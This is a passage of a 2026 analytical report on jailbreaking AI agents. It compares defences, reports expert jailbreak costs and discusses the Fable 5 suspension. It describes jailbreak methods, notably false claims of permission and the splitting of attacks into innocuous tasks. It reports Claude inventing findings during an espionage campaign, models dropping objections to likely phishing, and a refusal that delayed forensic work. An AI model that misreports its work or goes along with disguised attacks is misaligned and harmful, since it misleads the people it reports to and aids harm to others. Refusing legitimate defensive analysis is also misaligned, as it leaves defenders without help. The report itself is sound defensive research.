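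Both groups of researchers tested chatbots on questions about weapons. A classifier trained to block answers to such questions would not be designed to stop the invoice agent from paying a fraudulent bill. OpenAI has a broader monitor for agents, which checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. But the monitor runs while the agent is working, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

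### Rules on tool calls

Software that checks each tool call before carrying it out avoids this delay. Mia and colleagues describe several such systems. Progent follows the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the permissions it needs for its task. For example, a company might let its invoice agent pay only registered suppliers, up to $5,000 at a time and ten times a day. Progent compares the name and arguments of every tool call with such rules and blocks any call that breaks them, whatever led the model to make it. It can narrow the agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them.

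AgentSpec lets developers write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent is about to change a supplier's bank details and the new account is not on file, AgentSpec stops the action. ShieldAgent extracts its rules from policy documents and checks the agent's trajectory against them. AgentSpec checks each step separately, so it can miss harm that builds up over several permitted steps. ShieldAgent checks more of the trajectory but depends on extracting the rules correctly.

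CaMeL is designed to stop attacks hidden in the data an agent reads, and it assumes that the user is trustworthy. It derives the agent's plan from the user's request and treats everything the agent reads later as data that cannot change the plan, so hidden text in an invoice cannot add a payment. But if the user requests a fraudulent payment, that payment becomes part of the plan. CaMeL's security policies could block it only if someone had written a suitable rule. AttriGuard, which tests whether a tool call stems from the user's request or from something the agent read, has the same weakness.

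Least-privilege limits still help in this case because they don't depend on who the attacker is. With the limits above, a completely jailbroken invoice agent could lose the company at most $50,000 a day. If the attacker can also get the agent to register a false supplier, the supplier list no longer protects the company, but the spending cap still does. The cap holds only if every payment goes through the checking software and the attacker cannot change the rules. It also doesn't stop the agent from producing harmful text, because that requires no tool call.

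Mia and colleagues tested only defences that act on the model's input, internal processing or output. They did not test these systems, so their results don't show how much legitimate work such rules would block.

### Sixteen defences on the same agent

Mia and colleagues tested 16 defences on an agent whose replies came from either Qwen3.5-4B or Llama-3.1-8B. They measured false refusals with 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and repeated the nine attacks they had run on the undefended Llama agent. These are the Llama results for seven of the defences:

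| Defence | How it works | Average attack success | Harmless prompts refused | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.6 s |
| Prompt Guard | screens the prompt with a classifier | 0% | 100% | 14.2 s |
| Paraphrase | rewords the prompt | 0.7% | 33.2% | 41.5 s |
| JBShield | adjusts internal activations | 3.6% | 87.6% | 11.0 s |
| SafeProbing | checks for signs of harm during generation | 5.1% | 6.4% | 15.5 s |
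| Self-Reminder | adds a safety reminder to the instructions | 6.4% | 22.0% | 14.7 s |
| Self-Eval | has a model judge whether the text is safe | 17.8% | 5.2% | 14.4 s |
| SmoothLLM | tests randomly altered copies of the prompt | 20.0% | 10.0% | 59.3 s |

Prompt Guard refused all 200 harmful prompts in the full set but also all 250 harmless ones, giving it an accuracy of 44%. A classifier that refuses everything is useless, but this result may reflect how the researchers set it up more than what it can do.

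SafeProbing offers the best balance in the table, but it needs access to the model's internals, and on Qwen it roughly doubled the response time. Other defences also behaved differently on the two models. Self-Reminder refused 22.0% of harmless prompts on Llama but only 4.8% on Qwen. PARDEN, which asks the model to repeat its own answer and treats a failure to do so as a warning sign, made Qwen more vulnerable to plain harmful requests: 44.3% succeeded, compared with 3.7% with no defence.

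A separate test on AgentHarm tasks shows that a check on the reply can miss unsafe planning and memory content. Self-Eval reduced harmful final replies to zero under all three attacks that Mia and colleagues tried: TRACE, MINJA and AgenticRed, which evolves jailbreak prompts automatically. Yet under TRACE, the judge rated 94% of the agent's planning unsafe with Self-Eval and 91% without it. For memory content under MINJA, the figures were 96% and 93%. Self-Eval also raised the average time per task under TRACE from 122 to 503 seconds.

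Self-Eval does not clean memory, so the memory figure is unsurprising. The planning figure matters more, because blocking a reply does not undo actions the agent has already taken.

These rankings may not carry over to stronger models, which have more safety training and can follow a defensive instruction more reliably. Mia and colleagues also used standard attacks, not attacks redesigned to beat each defence. A determined attacker would adapt and would probably achieve higher success rates.

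### Expert attackers and repeated attempts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs people to do this adapting. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, in a test of biological misuse, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025).

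More recent figures, for cybersecurity, are still in hours. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request in the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, Penligent reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some of them within hours. The testers had far more access than an ordinary user. OpenAI had also searched for such jailbreaks itself, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours for automated attacks, according to its *GPT-5.6* system card.

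Astra did better in tests by four private firms. The firms could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, but none found a jailbreak that both got around OpenAI's policies and left the model capable enough to be useful. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with software exploits, and it added protections against them.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, estimated the cost of an attack in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same automated attacks on four models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. This is consistent with AISI's success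 against GPT-5.6, because FAR.AI simulated an attacker with little expertise and held back some attacks.

Differences between models in resistance to jailbreaks seem to depend more on investment in safeguards than on general ability. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that capability test scores explain only about 10% of the variation. Attackers are also improving. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

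Automation lets an attacker make many attempts, so even a low success rate can be enough. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 92% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent. If 5% of requests always worked and the rest never did, repeating the same request 50 times would not help the attacker. OpenAI's tests of Astra against attackers that adapt over a conversation count the model as successful only if it resists every attempt within the attacker's budget.

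Defenders can also penalise failed attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failure carries a 10% chance that the provider bans the account, the attacker succeeds before being banned with probability 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), or about 34%, compared with 92% without bans. This protection disappears if the attacker can keep opening new accounts, and bans can't stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

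### Why filtering cannot be complete

One general reason to expect that some attacks will always get through is that attackers can disguise their requests. The model may be able to decode a disguise that the filter cannot, which is likely if the filter is a smaller, cheaper model. The filter then cannot distinguish harmful requests in that disguise from harmless ones, so it has to block both or allow both.

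This argument holds only if the filter has less to go on than the model, blocking all such text would disrupt too much legitimate use, and the model still works well when the request is disguised. Each condition can fail. A probe on the model's activations may detect the meaning once the model has decoded the text. Few customers need to write to an invoice agent in cipher, so an operator could block it. Disguise can also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that had worked against the older classifiers, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other.

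The other reason is a lack of context, which is harder to fix. The same question can come from a student or a poisoner, and the same change of bank details can be routine or part of a fraud. If one in 10,000 people who ask a question intends harm, a filter that checks only the question must either let that person through or block the other 9,999 as well. More context helps, and OpenAI has extended its monitoring across conversations for high-risk users. But an attacker can divide the work between accounts or companies so that no single provider sees the whole plan.

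Both arguments show that gaps are likely to exist, but not that they are easy to find. OpenAI accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. Sharma and colleagues explain why that could be enough protection against weapons projects. Their most successful bounty hunter got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a project needs ten such answers in a row and each has a 60% chance, the chance of getting them all is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker cannot retry, for example because a novice can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

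The reply is weaker for agents whose harmful actions are short. A fraudster who wants one payment has to succeed only once and can see immediately whether the attempt worked. Making a jailbreak more expensive deters that fraudster only if it costs more than the agent is allowed to pay out.

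## What deployed systems have shown

If no safeguard stops every jailbreak, companies and governments have to decide which jailbreaks are serious enough to act on. The US government faced that decision in June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic launched two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The system sent these requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. This happened in less than 5% of sessions.

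Before the launch, an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The model also refused to help another outside tester with single harmful requests about cyberattacks, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic disclosed this at launch and said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible.

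On 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to the Mythos or Fable models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

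The government said it imposed the restrictions because military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use or obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Lutnick did not explain why that risk made the restrictions necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the legal basis odd because the rule he cited covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of users, while the order applied to foreigners everywhere.

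Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* linked the directive to a jailbreak. The company said it understood that the government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

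Anthropic added that thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the US government and AISI, had found no universal jailbreak. It did not repeat that AISI had made progress towards one. Anthropic also argued that a narrow finding should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied it to every company.

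The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak more fully. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only the identification. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

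Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The company reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier is unlikely to have made an unsafe model safe.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) took a harsher view in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, writing that people had bypassed the model's safeguards against use in cyberattacks within days of its release. His account and Anthropic's fit the same events, but the two disagree about how much a bypass matters if other models already offer everything it unlocks.

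### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only unlocks requests in this safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour but is not universal. Anthropic considers Amazon's finding minor.

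The comparison with other models supports that judgement for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It is weaker evidence about the technique itself, because a request that gets Fable 5 to find easy flaws might also get it to find difficult ones that weaker models would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but does not describe trying it on harder software, which would have been the best test of whether the jailbreak was narrow.

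The pseudonymous researcher Pliny the Liberator has also publicly claimed broader success. In June, he said he had got around Fable 5's safeguards by using several agents together. Anthropic replied that his examples did not show a jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). In July, Pliny announced a universal jailbreak but withheld the method. Without the method or an independent test, outsiders cannot tell how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on.

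### What standard a regulator should apply

One possible standard is that a model must have no known jailbreaks. Willison (2026) quotes a news report from the week of the suspension that described this as one way, though possibly an impossible one, for Anthropic to satisfy the government. This standard would have excluded all three Claude models that Franco tested. It would also discourage companies from looking for jailbreaks, because finding one could take their product off the market.

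Anthropic is drafting an alternative with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The alternative would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on added capability and breadth. It would probably score higher on ease of use, because asking a model to fix a codebase takes little skill.

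This approach is more practical, but the companies that design it would be scoring their own products. Comparing new models with existing tools also means that each release can pass if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, even as the total danger keeps growing. A regulator would also need a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do before any of these models existed.

The government does not seem to have applied a consistent standard. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed the public launch of GPT-5.6 after the government raised concerns about that model too. For about two weeks, only a small group of government-vetted partners had access. The White House then approved a wider release despite AISI's universal jailbreaks, some of which let the model carry out long agent tasks, including developing exploits.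 *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, calls AISI's findings arguably worse than what Amazon found in Fable 5.

All users lost access to one model because of a narrow jailbreak, while another model went on sale despite several universal ones. AISI's privileged access does not fully explain this difference. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to set a threshold by 1 August for which models need government attention. That threshold concerns a model's ability in cyberattacks and does not settle how serious a jailbreak must be before the government intervenes.

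A better rule would base suspension on evidence that a jailbreak adds substantial harmful capability across many tasks and that the company can't contain it quickly. The government would also have to show the company that evidence. According to Anthropic, the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak when the order took effect in June.

### What attackers have done

The best-documented real attack using a jailbroken agent was detected by Anthropic in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state was using the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful.

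The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software divided the operation into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness, develop an exploit and use it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

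Claude also made the operation less effective. It overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. The deception worked well enough for the attackers to get into several networks, but monitoring over a longer period exposed activity that checks on single requests had missed. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over ten days and notified affected organisations.

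Less organised attackers use similar lies. The security group Cisco Talos collected prompt logs from computers running coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the users had exposed the logs by accident and had mostly used closed models. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) reports finding no sophisticated encodings or tricks. Most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied.

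Such claims work because a model usually lacks the context to check them, a problem that also limits filters. In one case, a model warned that a bulk email operation resembled phishing because the recipients had never signed up. The user replied that the recipients were former customers. The model then dropped its objection and suggested an innocent explanation for the evidence against him.

The models sometimes refused, but often too late. One user asked a model for tools to test a home network's defences against floods of traffic. The model objected only when the real purpose became clear, after it had already built the basic tool. The user appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could take part in an attack. Another model refused to look for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram, so the attacker switched to a model without safety restrictions. That agent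 then copied a database of more than 1,300 users.

Some attackers also put their claims of permission in files that the agent read at the start of every session, so they didn't have to repeat them. One operation that collected stolen passwords gave its agent a list of 121 types of command it could run without asking. Rules on tool calls can protect a company whose agent comes under attack, but an attacker who runs the agent also writes its rules.

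These records are good evidence that misuse happens and that simple deception can be enough, but they can't show how often attempts fail. Ten successful operations could come from 20 attempts or 20,000, and an attempt that the model refuses at once leaves little for investigators to find. The Talos logs also come from people careless enough to expose them, who may be less skilled than other attackers. Anthropic can see only what happens on its own models, and the most capable attackers may deliberately go elsewhere, as Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out.

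It is also hard to say how many of the logged cases were jailbreaks, because some users were probably doing authorised security work. Talos judged at least one of them to be a legitimate researcher. Laboratory tests avoid this problem because the researchers know that every request is harmful.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while taking part in an authorised evaluation for which OpenAI had relaxed their safeguards. It was the most prominent agent incident of the year, and it was not the result of a user's jailbreak.

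### When a jailbreak is unnecessary

For the attacker who switched models in the Telegram case, switching was easier than finding a better jailbreak. Because open-weight models are available with their refusals removed, jailbreaking a closed model makes sense only if its extra ability is worth more to the attacker than the jailbreak costs. FAR.AI estimates that jailbreaking Fable 5 costs more than $14,000, so a criminal who expects the stronger model to bring in an extra $5,000 would do better with an open one.

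As open models improve, this extra value shrinks. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026. The model was competitive with the leading American models of the time on structured cybersecurity tasks, but weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In June, AISI warned that open models could soon match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

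On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available agent software for hacking, combined with cheap open models or commercial ones accessed through illegal resellers. Much of this software was originally for authorised security testing. The best-known example, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

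Resold access to a commercial model gives attackers different advantages from an open model. The safeguards remain, but the provider may not know who is using the model, and an attacker whose account is banned can buy another.

The NCSC also said that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. An organisation worried about these attacks may therefore benefit more from fixing its own systems than from better safeguards on closed models. Safeguards matter most where the closed models are still well ahead, as Mythos 5 was when Anthropic restricted it.

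### Checking who is asking

In many of the logs, attackers succeeded by falsely claiming to be security professionals. Access limits and user verification address this by having the provider check users in advance and give approved ones a model with fewer restrictions, so the model doesn't have to judge the claim itself. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5 and planned a similar programme for biologists. It also keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to look for attacks that are visible only across many requests.

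Providers can also verify that a user has permission to test the target. In some of the Talos cases, the model prompted the user for proof of authorisation, such as a link to a bug bounty programme or a written agreement. A provider could go further and require the user to prove control of the server by placing a code on it. This would stop someone who merely claims to own the server, but not an intruder who already controls it.

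These measures hinder some honest users. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are malicious, and a classifier flags 4% of the million. Even if it catches all 100, 39,900 of the 40,000 flagged sessions are harmless. On Fable 5, a weaker model answers those users, which is better than a refusal but may not help with a difficult vulnerability.

A refusal can be most harmful during an emergency. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that when Hugging Face was investigating the July break-in, its main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response. Attackers can choose an unrestricted model, but defenders can do so only if they have prepared one, or obtained approved access to a stronger model, before the attack begins.

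Approval programmes favour large, established organisations, which can prove who they are more easily than independent researchers. The programmes also make approved accounts valuable to thieves and resellers. Identity rules can work badly without the means to enforce them. During the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so an order aimed at foreigners also cut off every American customer.
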